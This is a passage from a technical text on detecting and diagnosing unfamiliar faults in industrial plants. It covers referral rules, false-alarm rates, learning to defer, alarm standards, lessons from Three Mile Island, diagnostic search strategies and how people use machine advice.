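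Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that this failure can be arbitrarily bad. In one of their examples, every known class is equally likely. With two known faults, the classifier assigns 50 per cent to each whether the chance of a novel fault is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so no confidence cut-off can separate those two situations.

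The best rule therefore needs a second quantity. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, show that the plant should refer a case when

r + βg > λ

Here r is the model's expected error if the case is familiar, and g is how many times more likely the input is among unfamiliar cases than among familiar ones. The weight β rises with the cost of missing an unfamiliar case. The plant chooses the limit λ so that the model still handles at least a set share of familiar cases, such as 90 per cent. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form, which reduces to Chow's rule when β is zero.

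Estimating g is difficult because nobody knows what unfamiliar cases will look like. Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained only on familiar data can be guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every possible kind of unfamiliar case. They suggest also recording unlabelled inputs from live operation, which include both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and training a model to estimate g from them. This may suit a camera that often records new products. At a plant where a novel fault occurs every few weeks, a month of recordings might contain none, and the estimate would mostly reflect new operating conditions.

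A plant can refer a case if either the confidence is too low or the novelty score is too high. This is cruder than the combined rule because it can miss a case that is moderately doubtful on both measures. However, engineers can set and check each threshold separately, and the person who receives the case can see which threshold triggered the referral.

### Why most novelty alerts are false

Novel faults are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a model checks a machine once a minute, raises a false alert on 0.5 per cent of checks, and detects 90 per cent of novel faults, which occur once every 50 days. It would raise about 400 false alerts for every novel fault it detected.

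- There are 1,440 checks a day, so the model raises 1,440 × 0.005 = 7.2 false alerts a day.
- Over 50 days that makes 360 false alerts, against an average of 0.9 true ones.
- About one alert in 400 is true.

At 50 per review, the plant spends about 20,000 for each novel fault it detects. That is worth paying if the fault would have wrecked a reactor, but not if it would have spoiled one batch. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent would hardly change the proportion of alerts that are true, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it.

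Visual inspection has the same problem in a milder form. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021) cites older figures showing that automated inspection detects up to 98 per cent of defects, with about 2 per cent false alarms. At those rates, a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, 10 of them defective, would produce about 200 false alerts and 10 true ones each day.

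A persistence rule reduces false alerts by waiting until the score has stayed high for several checks in a row. This works best when false alerts are independent, because three in a row will then almost never happen by chance. But a new product or a loose sensor can keep the score high for many minutes, so false alerts tend to come in runs. The table assumes that each false alert has an even chance of continuing into the next minute, and counts consecutive ones as a single alert.

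| Checks needed in a row | False alerts a day, if independent | False alerts a day, if in runs | True alerts, if in runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1 in 201 | None |
| 3 | One in 15 years | 0.9 | 1 in 51 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | Practically none | 0.2 | 1 in 14 | 4 minutes |

These figures also assume that a detected fault keeps the score high. A valve that sticks only now and then may never produce five high scores in a row, so a rule such as "three of the last five" is safer for such faults. A camera usually photographs each part once, so a persistence rule has to wait for the same defect on several parts, which lets the first few defective parts through.

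Grouping can also combine alerts from different models. When one failing pump disturbs a dozen measurements, the operator should receive one case with a dozen signals attached. If the software sends the first alert at once and adds the others as they arrive, grouping adds no delay. However, the software may add a second, unrelated fault to the same group, and nobody will look at it separately.

Ranking alerts by consequence doesn't reduce their number, but it changes which ones wait. An alert with a 1 per cent chance of being a fault that costs 500,000 has an expected cost of 5,000. An alert with a 20 per cent chance of being a fault that costs 2,000 has an expected cost of 400, so it should wait even though it is far more likely to be real. On a busy shift, nobody may reach the alerts with lower expected costs.

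### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses the same reviewer error rate for every case, but people are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer trains a router, a model that decides who should handle each case, on records of where the model and the people went wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the router and the classifier together to minimise

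average of [ (1 − r) × model error + r × person's error ]

where r is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it, and each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Engineers can add the cost of asking the person. Without that cost, the best router refers a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

The training data consist of past inputs, each with the correct answer and the person's answer. The method adds a "refer" output to the classifier and rewards choosing it on cases the person got right. Training classification and referral together lets the classifier specialize in cases people find hard. For example, if a steel inspector never misjudges a crack, a small model can refer cracks to the inspector and use its capacity to distinguish degrees of overfill.

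Most plants have only one recorded judgement for each past case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this with a single model of the whole team that takes the reviewer's identity as an input. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) extends the choice to cases where the person also receives the model's advice, which is closer to the way many factories would work.

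All this assumes that past performance predicts future performance, but people's accuracy varies even on familiar tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a router that tracks such changes and tested it on everyday photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. It raised the combined accuracy of model and expert by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a router that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest was not clearly different from zero.

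Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when an expert departed from that pattern, but the router receives such feedback only for cases it refers. If it stops referring cases to a tired person, it can't detect when that person recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest referring an occasional case to check.

The experiments on learning to defer kept the task fixed. A novel fault is a harder test because there are no records of how anyone performs on it. Suppose a new kind of bearing damage resembles an inner-ring fault, which the model has diagnosed correctly 98 per cent of the time and technicians 90 per cent. The router will probably leave the case with the model, whose possible answers don't include the new fault. The technicians might also do badly, but they can at least open the machine. A plant that uses learning to defer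 should therefore check each case for novelty first and send only familiar ones to the router.

No factory appears to have published a trial of learning to defer. The closest industrial evidence shows only that better routing could help. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) compared a specialist model with a general language model on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The specialist was right in 83.33 per cent of cases, and at least one of the two was right in 92.76 per cent, so a router that always chose the correct model would have beaten the specialist alone by more than nine percentage points. But both sources were machines, and every run belonged to one of six classes fixed in advance.

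### How many alerts people can handle

Process plants already have standards for alarm load. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes two of them, ISA-18.2 and its sister document IEC 62682. Both build on EEMUA 191, a guide written by companies that use alarm systems. EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition, which Tank Storage's *New Edition of EEMUA 191 Released* describes as aligned with the current standards.

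According to Emerson, which sells control systems, all three publications give a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage. The figure rests largely on the practical experience of the companies that drafted the publications, so it is a starting point, not a measured human limit.

Twelve alarms an hour is 288 a day. The example model's 7.2 false alerts a day would use 2.5 per cent of that, but 40 such models would leave no room for ordinary alarms. Unfamiliar cases also take longer. At 12 an hour, an operator has five minutes for each, which may be enough for a known alarm with a written procedure but probably isn't enough to diagnose something new. A plant should therefore budget referrals by hours of work as well as by number. If each referral takes half an hour, 7.2 a day take 3.6 hours.

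In a university thesis, Hills compared companies' alarm records with the standards and found that the companies gave high priority to five to six times the recommended share of alarms. Ranking by consequence is of little use if so many alerts are marked urgent. A novelty alert probably shouldn't get high priority just because its cause is unknown.

Overload also makes reviewers less accurate. Rožanec and colleagues found that people labelled inspection images less accurately over time, and attributed the decline to fatigue. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022), which covers the inspection of logos on Philips shavers, warns that tired inspectors are more likely to miss defects when defects are rare. Reviewers could miss true alerts in the same way if only one in 400 is true. In the earlier example, if fatigue raises the reviewer's error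 rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the cut-off falls from 94 to 89 per cent. The plant should then send people fewer routine cases, which may also help them recover.

### What a referral should contain

The person who receives a case should be able to start diagnosing it without first having to find the data. For the reactor whose temperature reading rises three degrees above anything in the training data, a useful referral might look like this:

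| Contents | Example | What it helps the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | Both thermometers and the cooling-water flow over the past day | Whether the reactor is really hotter |
| Nearest known cases | Two earlier cooling faults, with the differences marked | Whether a known fault explains the readings |
| Recent changes | New product since 06:00; one thermometer replaced yesterday | Whether the change is legitimate |
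| Time left | 25 minutes to automatic shutdown at the present rate | Whether there is time to investigate |

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a control-room display with several of these elements. Cho and Lee based the design on the mistakes operators can make at each stage, such as trusting a faulty sensor, confusing two causes or misjudging the time available. The display shows possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the systems that contributed most to the result, any sensor problems, and the time remaining before the reactor shuts down automatically. Operators can also check whether the plant meets the conditions for starting each emergency-avoidance procedure.

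The design would need changes to handle a novel fault. It shows the leading diagnosis in a panel and reveals the alternatives only when the operator selects that panel, so the operator could see the name of the wrong fault first. A display for unfamiliar cases should put the novelty warning first and present known faults as comparisons. The display's listed contents also don't include recent maintenance or product changes. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators.

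For images, a referral can show where the model found something unusual. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) describes a tool used at Amedac that gives engineers who inspect chips a heatmap, an outline of the defect, a class name and a confidence score. The account comes from the tool's developers. The original image should stay visible beside the heatmap because the defect may be somewhere the model didn't mark.

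Good presentation can greatly improve how operators handle problems. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, cites a study in which better displays raised operators' success with abnormal situations from 70 to 96 per cent and cut the time they needed from 18.1 to 10.6 minutes. The displays covered the whole plant, so improving only the referral might help less.

The plant must also decide in advance who receives each referral and what happens if nobody answers. Hodge and colleagues recommend settling the immediate response to an alert before the model goes into use. A case with 25 minutes left must go to the operator on shift, while one with three weeks left can wait for the process engineer.

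### Signs that referral is failing

Bulk acknowledgement is usually the easiest sign to find. Operators confirm twenty alerts within a few seconds, too fast to have read them. This can be reasonable if all twenty have one obvious cause, so a supervisor should also check how often anyone opened the raw signals. The supervisor can also mix in cases with known answers. Rožanec and colleagues propose doing this with synthetic images to measure inspectors' attention. The results would also give the plant the reviewer error rate it needs for Chow's rule.

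Silenced alarms are harder to notice, because a quiet alert list looks like a healthy plant. Engineers can compare the stored novelty scores with the alerts people received. If scores still pass the threshold but no alerts arrive, someone has switched them off or a filter is hiding them. It is often worth fixing whatever triggers the alarms. Hills found that a few very frequent alarms distort a plant's performance figures, and recommends quickly repairing, replacing or removing whatever produces them.

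Queues can grow long even when there are few alerts. If one reviewer is always on duty, a review takes half an hour on average, and five models each send 7.2 alerts a day, the reviewer is busy 75 per cent of the time. Standard queueing theory then gives an average wait of 90 minutes before a review begins, assuming that alerts arrive at random and reviews vary in length. Adding a sixth model raises the workload to 90 per cent and the wait to four and a half hours, even though the reviewer still receives fewer than two alerts an hour, far below the limit of 12. The three-in-a-row rule delays each alert by two minutes, but with the runs of false alerts assumed in the table, it would cut the six models' total to about five alerts a day and the average wait to about four minutes.

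## Finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault

Once a case reaches a person, the work changes from detection to diagnosis. A technician can often recognise a familiar fault from its symptoms, but has to narrow down the cause of an unfamiliar one step by step, sometimes while the plant's condition worsens.

### The order of work

For the reactor whose temperature reading has risen three degrees, the work has six steps:

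1. Stabilise the plant. If the temperature is near a limit, cut the feed or increase the cooling.
2. Check the sensors. Compare the reading with a second thermometer.
3. Establish what changed. Look at the product, the raw materials, recent maintenance and the software.
4. List the possible causes, with one entry for a cause nobody has thought of.
5. Choose the test that best separates the causes, and repeat until one remains.
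6. Confirm the cause by repairing it or by reproducing the fault.

Stabilising comes first because nobody can predict how long a diagnosis will take. However, it can destroy evidence. For example, a stopped bearing no longer vibrates, so operators should save detailed recordings before a stop if doing so doesn't delay the stop. The later steps often overlap, and the technician may return to the list of changes after a surprising test result.

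How far to pursue the cause depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. *Diagnostic reasoning in action* distinguishes diagnosis for explanation, compensation, repair and punishment. An operator who has to compensate for a blocked cooling line only needs to know that the reactor is losing too little heat. The mechanic needs to know which section of pipe is blocked, and the process engineer wants to know where the debris came from. If managers want someone to punish, the search may stop at the last person who touched the equipment.

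### Stabilising the plant without a diagnosis

The nuclear industry changed its emergency procedures after the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the President's Commission that investigated it, mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped from the reactor. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators also saw a high water level in one vessel, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency water supply.

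Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Derivan, the shift supervisor there, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. A fault that is new to one crew may already be known at another plant, so it is worth calling the manufacturer and any similar plants early in a diagnosis.

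*Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that before the accident, operators had to diagnose the cause of a fault to know which procedure to follow. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment named in the procedure was broken, and a wrong one could lead them to the wrong procedure.

IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), a review by the United Nations' nuclear agency, calls such procedures event-oriented. It describes three alternatives, which differ in what the operators have to establish:

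| Type of procedure | What operators establish | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Event-oriented | Which event started the trouble | Follow the best response to that event |
| Symptom-oriented | Which measurement is outside its safe limits | Bring that measurement back |
| Function-oriented | Which safety function is failing, such as heat removal | Restore it, if necessary with backup equipment |
| State-oriented | The state of all safety functions together | Move the plant from that state to a safe one |

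The last three suit novel faults because the response doesn't depend on the cause. Nobody can list every event that might overheat a reactor, but there are only finitely many states that call for different actions. In a chemical plant, the vital functions might be removing heat, limiting pressure and keeping the contents inside the vessel. If heat removal is failing, operators can cut the feed before they know whether the cause is debris, a worn pump or something else.

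This protection usually reduces production. The IAEA accepts that the response need not be the best one for the actual event, as long as it protects the function until the diagnosis is complete. *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986), a report on a Nordic research project, states that the general instruction amounts to a shutdown in most unknown situations. This creates a conflict for operators, who take professional pride in keeping the plant running. A plant can reduce the conflict by deciding beforehand who may order a stop and at what reading.

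*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warns that different accidents can have similar symptoms, which may lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. The approach also requires working sensors and a correct list of vital functions. If a chemical plant's list leaves out the cooling of a storage tank, the procedure won't protect that tank.

Many nuclear operators therefore use both kinds of procedure. In one country that the IAEA describes, control-room operators follow the event-oriented procedure while a shift technical adviser monitors the overall state of the plant. If the state reaches set limits, the adviser orders the operators to switch to the state-oriented procedure. This limits the damage a wrong diagnosis can do, because the adviser checks the results without following that diagnosis. A factory could copy this by having one person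 check that the reactor stays within its limits while another looks for the cause of the fault.

### Checking the sensors and finding what changed

Many measurements have no second sensor to compare with. Engineers can often check them against the laws of conservation. What flows into a vessel must either flow out or accumulate, so

imbalance = inflow − outflow − rate of accumulation

should be close to zero. *The use of mass and energy balances for observation* (1980) proposes such balances for diagnosis and states that the method also covers unforeseen and multiple failures. This makes sense because mass and energy are conserved whatever has broken.

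Suppose a tank receives 100 kilograms a minute, its outflow meter reads 92 and its level is steady. Eight kilograms a minute are unaccounted for, so either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. The outflow goes into a second tank, which discharges 90 kilograms a minute while its contents grow by 10 kilograms a minute. The second tank must therefore be receiving 100, so the outflow meter reads low and nothing is leaking. This assumes that the second tank's sensors are correct, but a single bad meter explains all the readings, whereas a leak would also require at least one sensor error.

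The next step is to find when the readings first became abnormal and what people did to the plant shortly before. Comparing similar equipment can also help rule out causes. If an identical reactor on the same cooling water is running normally, the shared water supply is probably not the cause.

A change made shortly before a fault may not have caused it. If people at a plant make 12 changes a day at random times, the chance that at least one falls within the two hours before any given fault is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent. A change is much more likely to be the cause if it can physically explain the readings, or if undoing it makes the fault disappear.

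### How people search for a fault

In 1974, the engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen published an analysis of 40 recordings of technicians thinking aloud as they repaired electronic equipment in a workshop. Rasmussen's *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976) summarises the findings. The technicians rarely reasoned about the circuit as a whole. They made a rapid series of measurements, judged each one good or bad, and used a rough mental map of signal flow to choose where to measure next. They kept to this routine even when thinking carefully about the readings would have been quicker.

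This can be a reasonable practice. If a measurement takes ten seconds, a technician gains little by thinking for five minutes to avoid three measurements. When measurements were unpleasant or risky, the technicians did reason carefully about how the equipment worked. In a process plant, where one test may require a shutdown, this reasoning is worth much more.

Rasmussen also recorded operators starting up thermal power stations. The operators seldom mentioned exact instrument readings and seemed to know where to look without planning. They described detailed reasoning only when something unfamiliar came up. The recordings are only partial evidence of how operators diagnose faults, because they cover start-ups rather than fault searches and because experienced people can't put all of their thinking into words.

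Rasmussen later divided such work into three levels. At the skill level, an operator adjusts a valve smoothly without thinking about it. At the rule level, the operator recognises a situation and applies a known response, such as checking the pump when a vessel's level is high and its outflow is low. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so the operator has to reason from how the plant works. Operators need this last level to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, but their daily work mostly gives them practice in the other two. Goodstein adds that operators may forget important rules they rarely use, or confuse them with rules for everyday situations.

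Rasmussen also distinguished two ways of searching. Symptomatic search compares the readings with patterns from known faults. Topographic search compares the plant with a picture of normal operation and narrows down where the two differ. In Goodstein, symptomatic search includes recognising a pattern from memory, looking it up in a table of known faults, and testing a hypothesis by working out what readings it would cause. The demands on the person differ:

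| Strategy | Observations needed | Load on memory | Understanding of the plant needed | Experience of the fault needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic search | Many | Low | Simple | Little |
| Recognition | Few | Low | Not typical of the method | Much |
| Hypothesis and test | Few | High | Detailed | Little |

Recognition and tables of known faults both fail when no stored pattern fits. Topographic search still works because it requires only a description of normal operation, which engineers can check in advance. Testing hypotheses also works if someone understands the plant well enough to predict what a new fault would do. Topographic search is usually the better start because it is less demanding and can narrow the search to one area before anyone proposes a cause.

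Venkatasubramanian (2003) uses the same division to review diagnostic software. A classifier trained on labelled faults performs a kind of symptomatic search, so it has the same weakness as human recognition. Like topographic search, a detector trained on normal operation uses a template of normal, but it doesn't locate the fault.

A common rule for topographic search is the half-split, which means measuring near the middle of a chain. If the signal is good there, the fault lies further along. Repeating this on whichever half contains the fault finds the faulty stage in a chain of 16 in four measurements. The rule doesn't work inside a control loop, because the effects of a fault travel round the loop and can make every point in it look bad. Operators can sometimes break the loop by switching the controller to manual, if the plant can run safely that way.

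People can learn these strategies. Goodstein describes how Duncan and Gray trained three groups of people to diagnose faults in a chemical plant. One group received no explanation before practising. Another learned in simple terms how the plant worked. The third learned the same theory and also practised diagnostic rules, such as scanning the panels for the general area of the fault, then checking that area for valves in odd positions. On faults no group had practised, the theory helped somewhat and the group with the rules did best.

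Part of that advantage may have come from the extra practice in applying the rules. Some rules also described this particular plant, so the training might help less elsewhere. The study compares training methods and doesn't show how often experienced technicians would find an unfamiliar fault in a real factory. In the Nordic project, operators who took a course in diagnostic rules were very satisfied with it, but that is weak evidence that they diagnosed faults more accurately.

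Rouse, whose work Goodstein also describes, gives examples of rules for each kind of search. A symptomatic rule might apply to a car: if the engine won't start but the starter motor turns and the battery is strong, check the fuel gauge. A topographic rule is more general: if X depends on Y and Z, the output of X is bad, and Y works, check Z. People pick up symptomatic rules through experience, but they need training to learn topographic rules and to notice when their familiar rules no longer fit.

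### Choosing the next test

Suppose the reactor alarm has eight possible causes, all equally likely. If each test rules out half of the remaining causes, the first test leaves four, the second leaves two and the third leaves one. Checking the causes one at a time would take 4.4 tests on average and as many as seven.

In the reactor, four of the causes might be faults in the thermometer or its wiring, while the other four make the reactor itself hotter. A second thermometer separates the two groups. If it also reads high, the remaining causes might be a blocked cooling line, a worn cooling pump, deposits on the cooling surface and a more reactive raw material. The next check is the cooling-water flow, because a blockage or a worn pump lowers it and the other two causes don't. If the flow is low, the pressure just after the pump distinguishes a blockage from a worn pump, since a blockage further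 along the line raises it and a worn pump lowers it.

When some causes are more likely than others, each test should split the total probability as evenly as possible, rather than the number of causes. If one cause has a probability of 65 per cent and seven others have 5 per cent each, the technician should test for the likely one first. The search then takes two tests on average, compared with three if each test halves the number of causes.

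The time each test takes also matters. Suppose a loose connection has a 20 per cent chance of being the cause and takes 5 minutes to check, while a blocked pipe has a 50 per cent chance and takes four hours to open. Starting with the connection takes 5 + 0.8 × 240 = 197 minutes on average. Starting with the pipe takes 240 + 0.5 × 5 = 242.5 minutes, even though the pipe is the more likely cause. The general rule for such checks is to start with the one that has the highest ratio of probability to time.

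Tests can give wrong results too. If three independent tests are each right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is only 86 per cent. It is therefore worth repeating a test before dismantling expensive equipment because of its result.

### Allowing for a cause not on the list

Halving a list of possible causes works only if the true cause is on it. A technician who divides all the probability among the known causes makes the same mistake as a softmax classifier. Reserving some probability for an unlisted cause avoids this mistake.

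Suppose the technician reserves 5 per cent. A test then gives a result that has a probability of 0.01 under the known causes, averaged by how likely each one is, and 0.2 under an unlisted cause. Bayes' rule gives

P(unlisted) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0100 / 0.0195 = 51 per cent

One surprising result has made an unlisted cause, previously a remote possibility, slightly more likely than all the known causes together. A second, independent result with the same probabilities would raise its probability to 95 per cent. The technician should then stop working through the list, return to a topographic search and ask other people for ideas.

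The least reliable number here is 0.2, because nobody can know how likely a result is under a cause they haven't thought of. If the technician had used 0.05 instead, the answer would be 21 per cent. The exact probabilities matter less than asking how surprising each result would be if the leading explanation were true. Three mildly surprising results can be stronger evidence of an unlisted cause than one very surprising result, but they are easy to dismiss one at a time.

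### How people miss the cause

Fixation means keeping the first explanation after the evidence counts against it. Rasmussen links many failures to recognise serious conditions with routines that work well for more common problems, such as faulty instruments. If most strange temperature readings at a plant come from faulty thermometers, operators will usually be right to suspect the thermometer, but they will be more likely to miss the rare case of real overheating.

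At Three Mile Island, the valve stayed open for more than two hours. A person who arrived around the shift change noticed a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve and closed a backup valve. They hadn't spent those hours working from the earlier explanation. A plant can get the same advantage by asking someone who hasn't heard the current theory to look at the raw readings.

Fixation often lasts because people choose tests that can't prove them wrong. Suppose a technician thinks a fault is 80 per cent likely to be a worn pump and 20 per cent likely to be a blocked line. Finding low flow doesn't change these probabilities, because both faults reduce flow. But suppose high pressure after the pump is 90 per cent likely if the line is blocked and 5 per cent likely if the pump is worn. Measuring high pressure then raises the probability of a blocked line from 20 to 82 per cent. The textbook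 *Scientific system diagnosis* likewise recommends tests that challenge a hypothesis over tests that only collect more support for it.

Another mistake is to force a new fault into a familiar category. Goodstein warns operators against selecting information that fits a known disturbance when their instructions don't cover the symptoms. The technician with the blocked line might write "low flow, worn pump" and leave out the pressure because it doesn't fit. The risk is greater early on, when the fault hasn't yet affected every measurement and the symptoms match several known faults. Writing down the readings that the leading explanation doesn't account for makes this mistake easier to notice. A fault name from a classifier or a language-model assistant can encourage the mistake, because it gives everyone the same first explanation.

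Poor handover between shifts can undo a good diagnosis. If the outgoing shift writes "thermometer replaced", the incoming shift may assume that the problem is solved, although the new thermometer reads just as high. Goodstein reports that communication within crews can be a problem in complex and critical situations, and recommends training operators to explain their reasoning aloud. Interruptions during a shift have similar effects, so operators also need a clear procedure that they can return to. For an unsolved fault, a useful handover note lists:

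- the causes still possible, including "not on this list"
- each test so far, with its actual reading
- the causes ruled out, and the result that ruled out each one
- temporary changes, such as a controller in manual or a silenced alarm.

The actual readings matter because a later discovery may change what they mean. If the morning shift finds that the flow meter reads lower than the true flow, it has to reconsider every cause that the night shift ruled out from the meter's readings.

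### Confirming the cause

A repair confirms a diagnosis only if nothing else changed at the same time. If mechanics clean the cooling line on the day the plant returns to its old product, a normal temperature afterwards doesn't show which change solved the problem. The removed parts are better evidence, because debris in a pipe is hard to explain without a fault in the cooling line. Replacing several parts at once often gets the plant running sooner, but the cause may stay unknown unless someone examines each part.

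It takes longer to confirm that an intermittent fault has been fixed. If a fault occurs at random once every ten days on average, there is a 74 per cent chance of three days without a fault even if the repair did nothing. For 30 days, the chance is 5 per cent.

Where it is safe, reproducing the fault provides stronger evidence. Technicians can put the suspect part in a test rig, or partly close a valve to imitate a blockage, as Muraleedharan and colleagues did in their distillation plant. If the same readings return, the suspected cause can produce them. Another cause may produce them too, so technicians should compare the whole pattern of readings, not only the reading that set off the alarm.

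### Tools that narrow the search

Some software helps people search for the cause of a fault without identifying it for them. A contribution plot, for example, is a bar chart showing how much each sensor contributes to a novelty score. It can help people quickly choose where to look, but the largest bar doesn't always correspond to the faulty part.

Suppose the first thermometer in the PCA example is faulty and reads 3, while the second correctly reads 0, both in standardised units. PCA rebuilds the pair as (1.5, 1.5), which spreads the error to both thermometers and gives each a bar of 1.5² = 2.25. With many sensors, the error can spread across half the plant.

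A causal graph adds knowledge of how the plant works. Its arrows run from causes to effects, for example from the cooling pump to the water flow, and from the water flow to the reactor temperature. If the temperature is abnormal, an engineer can follow the arrows backwards and check whether each part is normal. This can reveal the cause of the fault, whereas a fault label may describe only a symptom.

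Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Multimodal Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection*, combine such a graph with neural networks. Experts enter the components, the ways they affect each other and the error codes associated with them. The program then works as follows:

1. It uses an error code to look up the components that experts associate with the problem.
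2. Someone records a signal from each of these components, and a neural network classifies it as normal or anomalous. A person inspects components that have no suitable sensor.
3. For each anomalous component, the program finds every component that could have affected it and checks those too.
4. It stops when no unchecked component could have affected an anomalous one.
5. It returns chains of anomalous components, called fault paths, each starting at a probable root cause.

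The first step is symptomatic, while the tracing in step 3 resembles Rouse's topographic rule. The program can also mark the parts of a signal that most influenced the network, so a technician can judge whether that influence makes sense. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Anomaly Detection and Complex Fault Diagnosis* (2023) applied an earlier version of the program to cars.

Bohne and colleagues tested the program on 4,000 artificial problems, each with 129 components. They used simulated detectors rather than trained neural networks, and set the probability that a detector gave the right answer. They counted a problem as solved only if the program found every true fault path and no false ones. The table shows some of the settings.

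| Faulty components | Most links per component | Detector accuracy (%) | Problems solved completely (%) | True fault paths found, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number tested | Any number tested | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | About 6 | 95–99 | 75 or more | 94 |
| 1 | About 6 | 90–95 | 50–75 | 79 |
| 1 | About 26 | 90–95 | 5–50 | 47 |
| About 6 | About 26 | 95–99 | 5–50 | 60 |
| About 13 | About 26 | 90–95 | Under 5 | 19 |

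With perfect detectors, the program solved every problem, so its reasoning works as intended. The other rows show how quickly small detector errors add up. If a diagnosis needs 20 checks and each is right 97 per cent of the time, the chance of no error is 54 per cent. More links between components mean more checks, and a false alarm can lead the program to search components unrelated to the fault. In one problem with 35 true fault paths, the program returned about 9,800 extra paths.

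Requiring complete solutions is a strict standard, and the program may be useful without meeting it. In every setting, it found on average at least 85 per cent of the true links between faulty components, though it often included false ones too. A technician could use the output as a shortlist and start by repeating the most important measurements.

Missed faults are harder for the technician to correct. When a detector wrongly classifies a component as normal, the program doesn't check the components behind it, so one error can hide a chain of faults. Checking one component beyond the last "normal" one would catch some of these errors. The test didn't measure how well people would do this, because it involved no people and assumed that users accepted every suggestion immediately.

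The results probably also overstate how well the program would handle novel faults. Its detectors learn to recognize specific known faults, and their accuracy could fall sharply on a fault they haven't seen. Bohne and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty could identify unknown anomalies, but classifiers often assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. A detector trained only on normal signals might detect novel faults better.

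The graph also leaves out some connections. It can help with a new fault that spreads along known connections, such as an unfamiliar kind of pump damage that lowers the water flow. But if a mechanic leaves a hot pipe touching the reactor's thermometer, the heat takes a route that no expert entered in the graph, so the program can't trace it. A technician standing beside the reactor might see the misplaced pipe immediately.

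## Using and checking machine advice during diagnosis

A technician searching for the cause of a fault often has machine advice to consider, such as a fault name from a classifier, a marked area on an image or a paragraph from a language model. The advice helps only if the technician accepts it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and acting against correct advice is called wrongful override. Either mistake can leave a person with machine advice doing worse than the machine alone.

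### How often a person can afford to overrule a model

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong in a share w of cases. A person overrules its wrong answers at a rate a and its right answers at a rate b. Overruling a wrong yes-or-no answer always gives the right one, so

error rate of the pair = w × (1 − a) + (1 − w) × b

The model alone has an error rate of w. The person therefore improves on it only if

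b < a × w / (1 − w)

The more accurate a model is, the fewer of its right answers a person can overrule before the pair does worse than the model alone. If the model is wrong in 2.5 per cent of cases and the person corrects every error, the limit is 2.6 per cent of the right answers. If the model is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, the limit is 43 per cent. A classifier's error rate can be much higher on unfamiliar inputs, so a person's readiness to overrule it may be useful there even if it does harm on routine cases.

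The formula gives all errors the same weight. It also overestimates the person's performance when a fault has many possible causes, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The strongest factory evidence comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, where Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recruited all 56 available workers from one shift for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They excluded six workers who ran out of time and two others, then analysed 9,600 assessments by the remaining 48.

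Each worker approved or rejected the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, at about ten seconds per image. Everyone saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and a picture of a good board for comparison. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong, but not how accurate it was. They randomly assigned 22 workers to see only the score and 26 to also see a heatmap that coloured the areas where the board differed from good ones.

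Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The board counts for workers in the table are averages per person, calculated from the published rates.

| | Balanced accuracy (%) | Defective boards approved, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 | Wrong predictions overruled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95.6 | 2 | 3 | – |
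| Workers with score only | 88.6 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 86.4 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 96.9 |

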